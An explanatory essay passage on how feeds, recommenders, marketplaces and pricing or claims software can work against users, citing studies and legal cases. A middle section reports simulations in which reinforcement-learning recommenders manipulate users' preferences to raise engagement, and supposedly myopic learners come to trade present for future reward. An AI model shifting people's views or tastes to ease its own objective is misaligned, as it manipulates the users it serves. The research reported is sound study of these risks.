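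It is also hard to separate users' choices from the effects of ranking. People tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them, as Milli and colleagues point out, so the ranking gradually shapes the list of followed accounts that an audit treats as the user's own choice. People who post also learn to write what the ranking promotes, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Both effects make a chronological baseline more like the ranked feed, so the audits may understate ranking's long-term effects.

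The best-known contrary results come from experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues, who published them in 2023, switched off the ranking for some users and measured affective polarisation, or how much people dislike the other political side. They found no significant effect at any point from two weeks to three months after the start.

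That result conflicts with the Twitter audit less than it seems to. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their political opponents straight after each post, whereas the Meta experiments measured general attitudes weeks later. Posts can irritate a person in the moment without making them think worse of the other party a month later. The lack of effect on attitudes doesn't show whether users wanted the posts, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that a ranked feed leaves people lastingly more hostile, which the audit alone can't support. Kalra's survey is also evidence against that claim.

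Facebook's ranking showed readers more posts from both political sides, especially their own, while Twitter's mainly added posts from the opposing side. A finding about one feed may not hold for another, or even for the same feed after an update, so the 2023 and 2024 audits of X may be out of date.

The results may also depend on who takes part. Kalra suggests that the people who volunteered for the Meta studies may have been less interested in toxic content than users in general. The Indian platform's users had agreed to experiments through its terms of service, so its sample wasn't limited to volunteers. The Twitter audit and the toxicity experiment have the same weakness as the Meta studies, because they relied on people willing to install a browser extension.

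It may also matter whether an experiment turns ranking on or off. The Meta experiments turned it off for people who had already been using it, often for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that turning ranking on shifted X users' political opinions, while turning it off had no comparable effect. An experiment that only turns ranking off could therefore miss a change that had already happened.

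## Can a system change the people it serves?

A recommender system learns from behaviour that it has helped to produce. It shows a person some items, the person clicks on one, and the system updates its predictions and chooses the next items. Using the system may also change the person. Someone who watches a few videos about bread may become interested in baking, come to believe something new about gluten, or get used to opening the app at breakfast. Their next clicks reflect the change, and the system learns from those clicks.

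Because of this feedback loop, a system can become more accurate without getting better at prediction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose operator scores it on how well it predicts clicks. The operator sees accuracy rise whether the software gets better at predicting the users it has or the users become easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict because their interests shift or because different people stay. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles, for example, may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away.

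Some systems are meant to change what their users do. If a car's collision warning works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen.

### Looking one step ahead, or two

Suppose a feed fills two slots in sequence to maximize clicks. A user has a 50% chance of clicking on a news report and a 40% chance of clicking on an angry commentary. Reports don't change the user's tastes, but seeing one commentary raises the chance of a click on the next commentary to 80%.

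| First item | Second item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Report | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Report | Commentary | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Commentary | Report | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Commentary | Commentary | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A one-step ranker picks the item most likely to get the next click, so it shows two reports. A two-step planner shows two commentaries, giving up 0.1 expected clicks now to gain 0.3 later. Engineers usually set how much later rewards count with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The planner opens with the commentary if 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0, it makes the same choices as the one-step ranker.

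The software only has to learn from past data that people who see a commentary early click more later. The planner's objective doesn't include anything about anger or taste.

The one-step ranker has no incentive to change users' tastes, but it can still change them. If the commentary's starting chance of a click were 51% instead of 40%, the ranker would show it first only because a click was more likely, and the user's tastes would shift just as far.

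Developers usually train planners with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders of this kind. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) noted in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice. All the evidence about planners below comes from simulations, in which researchers write the rules for how users' tastes change.

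### What happened in the simulations

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a feed that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side strengthens a user's existing preference, so each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user raises the chance of later clicks on left-wing articles, up to a maximum of 75%.

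The trained system exploited this rule. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist, whose clicks it could not influence, it recommended what that user already liked.

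Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The two-step planner meets this definition because, without that effect, the second commentary would still have only a 40% chance of a click, and the planner would show two reports.

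The simulated system gained little by tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best, and the rule earned a similar reward. They find it worrying that training still repeatedly produced tampering. But the result also suggests that an operator could sometimes give up tampering without losing much, though the crude rule will also have hardened some users' views by accident in its random phase.

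Carroll and colleagues used different rules for their simulated users, who gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect the feed to offer. This assumption is adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users with certain tastes also behave more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and closer to one another. One trained only for immediate engagement moved them in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender that plans ahead would benefit from shifting preferences, and they say that real settings may not all be like this.

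Operators might hope to keep a system from changing its users by training it only on the next click. Krueger and colleagues say that this hides the incentive to change users, meaning that changing them would still increase the system's reward, but the system behaves as if it would not. They used a simple game to test how well the incentive stays hidden. At each step, a learner can take half a point, but doing so lowers its next reward by a full point. A learner that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) should take the half point every time, and ordinary one-step learners did.

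Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of training that ran many one-step learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to pass up the half point had better scores when the outer loop compared them, so their behaviour spread. In many groups, the supposedly short-sighted learners ended up giving up immediate reward for later reward. Q-learning, a different one-step method, did the same in three of five runs without an outer loop.

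Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which reading an article always increases interest in similar ones. With the outer loop added, predictions became more accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. They tried to prevent this by rotating the learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit later from the changes it had caused in its users. The rotation worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

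A company could unintentionally create an outer loop by running several one-step rankers for three months each and keeping the one with the most returning users. This selects for anything that brings people back, including changes in the people themselves. Krueger and colleagues did not study companies' experiments, but selection works the same way in both cases.

### Seven weeks on X

The best field evidence that a feed can change opinions is an experiment Gauthier and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its ranked feed or its chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Most already used the ranked feed, so the evidence about turning ranking on comes from the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed.

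Among these people, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. The switchers were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side did not measurably change.

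For the 3,759 people who began on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The ranked feed showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and turning ranking off does not unfollow them. By the end, the switchers' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This would also explain why an earlier experiment in which people left Facebook reduced polarisation, while turning off its ranking did not, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow.

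However, the experiment did not turn ranking on and then off for the same people, so it did not test whether a changed opinion persists. The two groups had also been using different settings beforehand, and chronological users were slightly older and better educated, with more of them using X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey missed, such as how much control they like. The data on follows cover only 556 of the 1,206. The shift in opinion also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

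The experiment gives no evidence that X's software planned to change anyone's politics. X's published formula scores each post separately by adding up the predicted reactions to it, so it is more like the one-step ranker than the planner. The shift in opinion was therefore probably drift, although X's engineers may also have unknowingly selected for it when they tested which weights kept people coming back.

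### Habit and self-control

A feed can also change how much people use it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the others did. Using the apps less had made people want them less, so using them more presumably makes people want them more.

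To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% set them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who expected to stick to their plans without it would have had little reason to pay.

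Allcott and colleagues used both results in an economic model to estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes people as "inattentive to habit formation". This is evidence against the two-selves model's assumption that people know how weak-willed they are.

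The 31% estimate depends on the model and on a sample of people who volunteered through Facebook advertisements during the pandemic. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and think the tool alone would have had less effect. But the figure could be higher now or in the country as a whole, since the experiment predates the spread of short videos and reweighting the sample to resemble the country raised the estimate. The experiment measured use of whole apps, so it doesn't show how much of the habit comes from ranking, and a chronological feed or a group chat can be habit-forming too.

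### Is "addiction" the right word?

The word "addiction" has carried legal weight since March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently. Allcott and colleagues use it in an economist's sense, which requires only that present use increases future use and that people fail to cut down as planned. Their experiment found both, and they conclude that many people are addicted to social media.

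Psychiatrists also look for harm when making a diagnosis. The American manual of mental disorders, DSM-5, recognises gambling as a behavioural addiction but not social media use. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, adds gaming. In *Online Behavioral Addictions* (2025), the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza suggests that problematic social media use may fit ICD-11's category of "other specified" addictive disorders. According to *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, many scholars favour classifying it as an addiction in its own right. But without agreed criteria, estimates of its prevalence range from 3.5% to 25%.

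Other researchers think the field has assumed what it needed to prove. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* criticises the habit of reusing the criteria for drug addiction. Two of those criteria are salience, when an activity dominates a person's thoughts, and tolerance, when they need more and more of it. Someone who thinks about their friends all day and messages them more each year could meet both without having a problem. The objection also applies to Allcott and colleagues' figure that 41% of participants often or always had at least one sign of more severe addiction, because their questions drew on a scale based on such criteria. It doesn't affect their findings from payments and time limits.

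Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives. For the vast majority, Nesi says, "I do not think addiction is the right word to use" (quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise*, 2026). Ian Anderson's research with Wendy Wood, reported by Nature Asia (2025), suggests that the label encourages Instagram users to overestimate their addiction and may make them think worse of their own use.

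The two sides disagree about the facts less than their language suggests. A person can spend 48 unplanned minutes a day on an app without being ill. That lost time counts as a divergence from the user's interests, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a third of social media use is a disorder.

### Which preferences count?

If a system has changed what a person wants, we need to decide which of the person's preferences to judge it by, and that decision can reverse the verdict. Carroll and colleagues scored each simulated recommender's choices against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

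| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three when judged by users' preferences at the time, but the worst by either of the other standards. Judged by their earlier preferences, users would have got nothing from what it showed them. The last column shows the results when Carroll and colleagues penalised the system for recommendations that appealed only to the altered preferences. They call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which few operators would accept.

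None of the three standards is satisfactory. A system judged by a person's present preferences could overwrite their tastes and still score perfectly. If it is judged by their starting preferences, every change counts as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics of their own accord and would be poorly served by a feed based on their old tastes. The random feed is meant to approximate how people would develop if they could see everything and choose freely, but it also shapes them, depending on what others happen to have posted.

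Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests using people's advance choices as another standard. On their account, a feature is addictive if users choosing beforehand would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. This works well for habits, because people can compare what they planned with what they did. It works less well for adolescents, who may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. It also helps little with opinions, since people rarely plan what they will think about an issue such as Ukraine.

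Asking people afterwards whether they are glad to have changed has the opposite weakness, because a system that can change someone's tastes may also change what they approve of. But many good changes would pass only this test. If the angry commentary in the two-slot example were instead the first lesson of a chess course, dull at the start and absorbing later, the planner's calculations would be identical, and many users would be glad to have changed.

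The two cases differ partly in how the change comes about. Krueger and colleagues say they would not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. Some participants in the X experiment may have changed their minds for such reasons, and others because they saw the same claim repeatedly. The survey recorded participants' opinions but not their reasons for holding them.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. An operator could remove the incentive without deciding which preferences are right. But preferences could still drift, and someone would have to judge whether those changes were acceptable.

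## How do commissions, profit margins and personal prices work against buyers?

Software that ranks products can cost people money without changing what they want. It only has to put the wrong product first. Steering means directing a user towards an option because it pays the operator more. A short formula captures it:

score = user's surplus + λ × operator's commission

The user's surplus is what the product is worth to the user minus its price. The commission is whatever the operator earns from the sale, which could also be a profit margin or an advertising fee. λ (lambda) is the weight the operator gives its own income.

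In an invented example, product A gives the buyer a surplus of 40 and pays the operator 2, while product B gives 30 and pays 12. If λ, the weight on the operator's payment, is 0, the operator ranks only by the buyer's surplus, and A wins by 40 to 30. At λ = 0.5, A still wins, by 41 to 36. The two products tie on 42 at λ = 1, and B comes first at any higher value. A buyer who takes the top result then loses 10 in surplus, and the operator gains the same amount.

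The buyer loses at most λ times the difference in commission from any one swap. With λ = 2 and a difference of 10, B could be almost 20 worse for the buyer than A and still rank first. Steering can therefore do the most harm where commissions differ widely, and it does none where the best product also pays the highest commission.

Software can learn to favour high commissions without an engineer writing λ into the code. Suppose a shop trains its software to increase expected income, meaning the chance of a sale times the commission. If a visitor has a 10% chance of buying A, which carries a commission of 2, and a 5% chance of buying B, which carries a commission of 12, showing A earns 0.2 on average and showing B earns 0.6. The software ranks B first although the visitor is twice as likely to buy A. The buyer's interests affect the ranking only through the chance of a sale, and the same is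 true of a hotel list or a chatbot's sponsored answer.

### When bias raises prices, and when it helps

So far the prices have stayed fixed, but sellers respond to a ranking. In *A model of biased intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) studied consumers who rely on an intermediary to choose between sellers, when the intermediary favours one of them, perhaps because it owns that seller. They found that the effect of this bias on buyers depends on whether the interests of sellers and buyers conflict or are "congruent". Interests conflict when a seller earns more per customer by offering a worse deal, such as a higher price, and are congruent when whatever raises the seller's earnings per customer also makes the customer better off.

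Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle, which is worth 50 to every buyer and costs either seller 20 to supply. If the intermediary always recommends the better deal, the sellers undercut each other until the price is about 20, and buyers keep a surplus of 30. Now suppose the intermediary has a conflict of interest and recommends a favoured seller unless the rival's deal is better by more than 10. The rival can't charge less than 20 without losing money, so the favoured seller can charge nearly 30 and keep every customer. Buyers' surplus drops to about 20. They still get the same kettle, so an auditor who checked only the quality of the recommended product would find nothing wrong.

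Bias can help users under congruence, when what earns a site more also benefits its visitors. For example, two free review sites funded by advertising could each spend £600 on an improvement that is worth £1 to each visitor and, because people stay longer, brings in £1 more advertising per visitor. If a search engine splits 1,000 visitors evenly between them, each site would earn only £500 from the improvement, so neither makes it. If the search engine sends 700 visitors to one site, that site would earn £700, so it makes the improvement, and its visitors gain £700 between them. But 200 of those visitors would have been better suited to the other site. If the mismatch makes each of them £2 worse off, visitors still gain £300 overall, but if it makes each of them £4 worse off, visitors lose £100 overall.

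The model takes the bias as given and leaves out commissions from independent sellers, as Kittaka, Sato and Zennyo (2023) point out in *Self-Preferencing by Platforms*, a review of the economic research. Models that include commissions give conflicting results. In one of Zennyo's models, a marketplace that favours its own goods earns more from each visitor, so it cuts its commission to attract more visitors, and prices fall. But Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, found that when sellers compete for recommendations by offering commissions, both commissions and prices rise. Prices also rise with the number of competing sellers, the reverse of what normally happens. Buyers in their model gain from having an intermediary only if searching on their own would take enough effort.

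Commissions can also direct business to efficient firms, since sellers with low costs can afford to pay larger commissions. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) describes models by Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani in which this raises total welfare. But buyers in these models pay the full value they expect from the product, so none of the gain goes to them.

### What holds steering back

An operator that steers customers too aggressively toward what earns it more will lose some of them. Suppose the operator earns 10 more today by recommending B instead of A, and a regular customer is worth 100 in future commissions. Steering then pays only if it raises the chance of losing that customer by less than ten percentage points. The risk of losing customers protects people who buy often and can judge what they bought, such as someone who orders the same groceries every week. It does little for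 a person choosing a mortgage or a once-in-a-lifetime holiday, who may never find out about the better option.

*Non-Price Strategies of Marketplaces* (Belleflamme and Johnen, 2023) surveys the research on these limits. A marketplace needs both buyers and sellers, so it has a reason to give each side enough value to stay. But it tends to give too much weight to people who are close to leaving, which leaves loyal customers less protected. Most of the models also assume that buyers correctly work out how an intermediary is steering them and discount its advice accordingly. In recent work, Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi drop this assumption and find that steering does much more harm to people who make mistakes, because they systematically buy too much or buy the wrong thing.

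Marketplaces can profit from encouraging shoppers' mistakes. Johnen and Somogyi studied drip pricing, in which a site reveals shipping and service fees only late in a purchase. Shoppers underestimate the total, so they buy more. The marketplace has a stronger incentive to hide sellers' fees than the sellers do. Competition between sites does little to protect shoppers, because a site that shows its full prices at the start looks more expensive than one that doesn't.

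### The airline screens

Travel agents were using biased rankings long before the web. American Airlines gave travel agencies terminals for its SABRE reservation system, which listed other airlines' flights as well as its own. *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* explains that an airline that owned such a system could show its own flights first, even when a rival's was cheaper or more direct, and could charge other airlines for better placement. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was the competitive reason for building SABRE.

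Federal rules adopted in 1984 required unbiased displays, but arguments about what counted as unbiased soon followed. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported Delta's complaint that American had brought bias back through its use of flights' elapsed time. Many travellers care about elapsed time, but a system's owner can choose whichever neutral-sounding criterion favours its own flights. Delta, a competitor, calculated that American would gain $120 million a year if each of about 50,000 SABRE terminals diverted one $200 round trip a month, but the one trip a month was Delta's assumption.

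The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) scrapped most US rules for these systems, but readopted the ban on display bias at the time. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a system that favours certain airlines must state at the top of each page of results that the order is not neutral.

### Google Shopping

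Operators that sell their own products sometimes rank them above rivals' for reasons other than merit, a practice called self-preferencing. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its price-comparison service, Google Shopping, a prominent place in search results while demoting competing services. According to the Commission, traffic to Google's service in the UK had risen 45-fold since the practice began, and some rival sites there had suddenly lost 85% of their traffic.

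These figures show that ranking affects which sites people visit, but not whether shoppers paid more or bought worse products. A comparison site can lose traffic because a better one has replaced it. De Cornière and Taylor note that the US Federal Trade Commission and the High Court of England and Wales had both earlier declined to penalise Google over related practices.

Google lost its first appeal in 2021 and its final one, at the EU's highest court, in September 2024. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, has since banned self-preferencing outright, and in March 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Google Search was breaking the ban. In *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, an analysis of a recent antitrust case against Google, Decarolis and Li (2026) found that remedies directed at only one side of a market can reduce welfare by setting the interests of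 different user groups against each other.

### Amazon

Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers, and its goods tend to appear high in its search results, though this may simply be because they are popular. A study by Lam, summarised by Kittaka and colleagues, estimated that shoppers could be worse off if Amazon ordered results randomly. This is some evidence that the ranking is useful, but random order is a very low standard.

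Chen and Tsai studied products sold both by Amazon and by independent sellers, and checked how often Amazon recommended them as "frequently bought together" with something else. A product was about 8% less likely to be recommended when Amazon's own offer was out of stock, which a change in the product's popularity can't easily explain. Amazon also favoured independent sellers who paid for its warehousing and delivery, which might reflect better service for buyers. But the favoured recommendations did not necessarily lead to purchases, and Chen and Tsai infer that they may be bad for consumers. Lee and Musolff found that Amazon did not always recommend the seller with the lowest price and was more likely to recommend itself or sellers who used its delivery service.

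None of this measures how much shoppers lose. Etro (2024), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, concludes that the trade-offs are complex and that it is hard to show that Amazon enters product lines to exploit independent sellers. Banning Amazon from selling its own goods could also hurt shoppers. In several models that Kittaka and colleagues review, a marketplace under such a ban charges other sellers more, and prices rise.

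In a European settlement in December 2022, Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the offer behind its main purchase button, and to show a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price or delivery. Those commitments last five to seven years, so they still apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege, among other things, that Amazon biases its search results to favour its own products over ones it knows are better. The judge scheduled the trial for February 2027, so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

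### Meta's income from scam advertising

Selling advertisements to scammers sets a platform against its users more starkly than steering shoppers towards a worse product, because those shoppers still get a product. Jeff Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on 6 November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. The article is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

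Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, and the company bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If banning and doing nothing were the only options, a 95% threshold would make sense only if the company thought one wrongful ban was as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. A wrongful ban can seriously harm a small firm that depends on Facebook, but most people who have lost their savings to fraud would probably want a lower threshold.

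As an intermediate option, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more in its advertising auctions so that they would win fewer. This policy reduces the number of scam advertisements while increasing Meta's income from each one that remains. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall advertising revenue, which suggests that the policy did not make money for Meta.

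Personalisation made the problem worse for the people most at risk. According to the documents, users who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest. Someone who clicks on a fake investment offer wants a real investment, but the click mainly identifies them as a person who falls for such offers. This could happen without anyone at Meta intending it, but the decisions about how much to spend on fixing it were deliberate. One document from February 2025 barred the team that vetted advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. At the rate Meta had estimated, higher-risk scam advertisements brought in $3.5 billion over the same length of time, so the team could have removed less than 4% of that income.

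Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view", that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% was not a hard limit. Meta declined to give a corrected figure. It said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

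Meta's business in China, which Horwitz and Engen Tham described that December, gives a clearer idea of what the company could feasibly have done. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue coming from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. After Zuckerberg gave input on strategy, Meta asked the team to pause and then disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

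Santa Clara County sued Meta in May 2026 for penalties and restitution. Its complaint alleges that Meta targeted scam advertisements at people who had clicked on similar ones, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The complaint draws on the documents that Reuters had described, so it does not independently confirm them. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Reuters report "distorts our motives". In June, a federal judge threw out a separate suit over fraudsters' Facebook advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In another case, Meta argued that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, MediaPost reported that September in *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

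### Prices for each person

A seller that can predict how much each customer would pay can change the price instead of steering the customer. Personalised pricing means using data about a person to set that person's price. It differs from dynamic pricing, which moves everyone's price up and down with demand, and from price tests that assign higher and lower prices at random.

Economists point out that personalised pricing makes some people better off, but it can still reduce buyers' total gain. Suppose three buyers would pay at most 11, 7 and 4 for something that costs 2 to supply. The most profitable single price is 7, which gives a profit of 10. The first buyer gains 4, the second gains nothing, and the third doesn't buy. If the seller can estimate each buyer's limit and charges 1 less to be safe, the prices are 10, 6 and 3. Each buyer now gains 1, and the seller's profit rises to 13. Two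 of the three are better off, but the buyers' total gain has fallen from 4 to 3.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used real pricing experiments at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to study personalised prices. They found that more than 60% of customers would benefit, although customers as a whole would lose. Personalised prices therefore don't always mean higher prices. This is less reassuring if the people who pay more are those with the fewest alternatives, such as a patient who needs a particular drug, rather than those with the most money. Personalised pricing can also lead some groups to pay more without anyone intending it.

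### What the price tests found

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, tested the American grocery app Instacart. In September 2025, volunteers in five tests added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots. The researchers collected data from 437 people and could use 193 of the submissions.

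About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the biggest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Whole baskets varied by about 7%, which Groundwork Collaborative converts into "about $1,200 per year" for a household of four.

The $1,200 is the gap between a family that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random for each test, as it says, most families would get a mix of high and low prices, and the differences would largely cancel out. The researchers tested whether prices depended on age, race, gender, income or how often people used Instacart, and found only small differences that could have been due to chance. The study is therefore evidence of price experiments but not of personalised pricing, although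 with 193 volunteers spread over five baskets, the researchers might have missed a modest effect.

Random tests can still work against buyers. Instacart's own marketing material said that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment", and the purpose was to help shops learn where they could charge more. Some of the displayed discounts also varied between shoppers. Everyone at one store paid $4.99 for ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the same price looked like a better deal to some shoppers than to others.

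Instacart said that retailers set their own prices, that only ten of them ran such tests, and that most customers saw the standard price. It also said the tests used no personal data, although brands might use data on shoppers' behaviour to target discounts. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart, and Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices and adding its own charge. On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended the tests, as the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The quick reversal suggests that reputation restrains an operator once customers can see what it is doing, but exposing the practice took hundreds of coordinated volunteers.

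On a ride-hailing app, software sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. They reported in June 2025 that Uber's typical share of the fare had risen from 25% to 29% after the company introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. On some trips Uber kept more than half. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and the study can't show whether two passengers would pay different fares for the same journey.

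### Health insurance claims

An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so a system that helps decide claims has the same conflict of interest as a shop's ranking, with far more at stake for the user. In the United States, the dispute has centred on Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each older person they cover. The insurer therefore keeps more of that sum when it pays for fewer days in a nursing home.

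UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company. They allege that it used the program's estimates to override doctors and cut off care, and that the program has an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth denies this and says the program guides planning but does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

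The 90% figure is the share of refusals that were overturned when patients appealed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably below 90%, but a low appeal rate means many mistakes could go uncorrected.

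A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024, based on UnitedHealthcare's own records, that the insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing alone doesn't show that software caused the increase, since managers could also have told human reviewers to be stricter.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a much simpler tool, which flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna said that the tool sped up payment for routine tests and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment. If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors were approving the software's decisions without reading the files. California responded to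 such reports with a law, in force since January 2025, that requires a doctor or other licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary.

### What operators must disclose

New York was the first American state to require a notice about personalised prices. With some exemptions, a company must tell the customer: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't reveal which data the company used or whether that data raised or lowered the price. The notice also might not cover tests like Instacart's, if those really assigned prices at random without personal data.

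Since May 2022, sellers in the European Union have had to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means. Online marketplaces must also explain the main factors behind their rankings and label paid results. Under a separate EU regulation, platforms that give their own products an advantage must describe it to their business users.

Some American legislators want to ban the practice instead. A federal bill introduced in July 2025 would prohibit automated systems from using personal data to set individual prices, but would exempt loyalty schemes and other broad discounts. In the same year, the sponsors of a similar bill in Colorado withdrew it after industry opposition, and the sponsor of one in California postponed it after the state senate had narrowed it to groceries.

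## Do chatbots put sponsors and approval before users?

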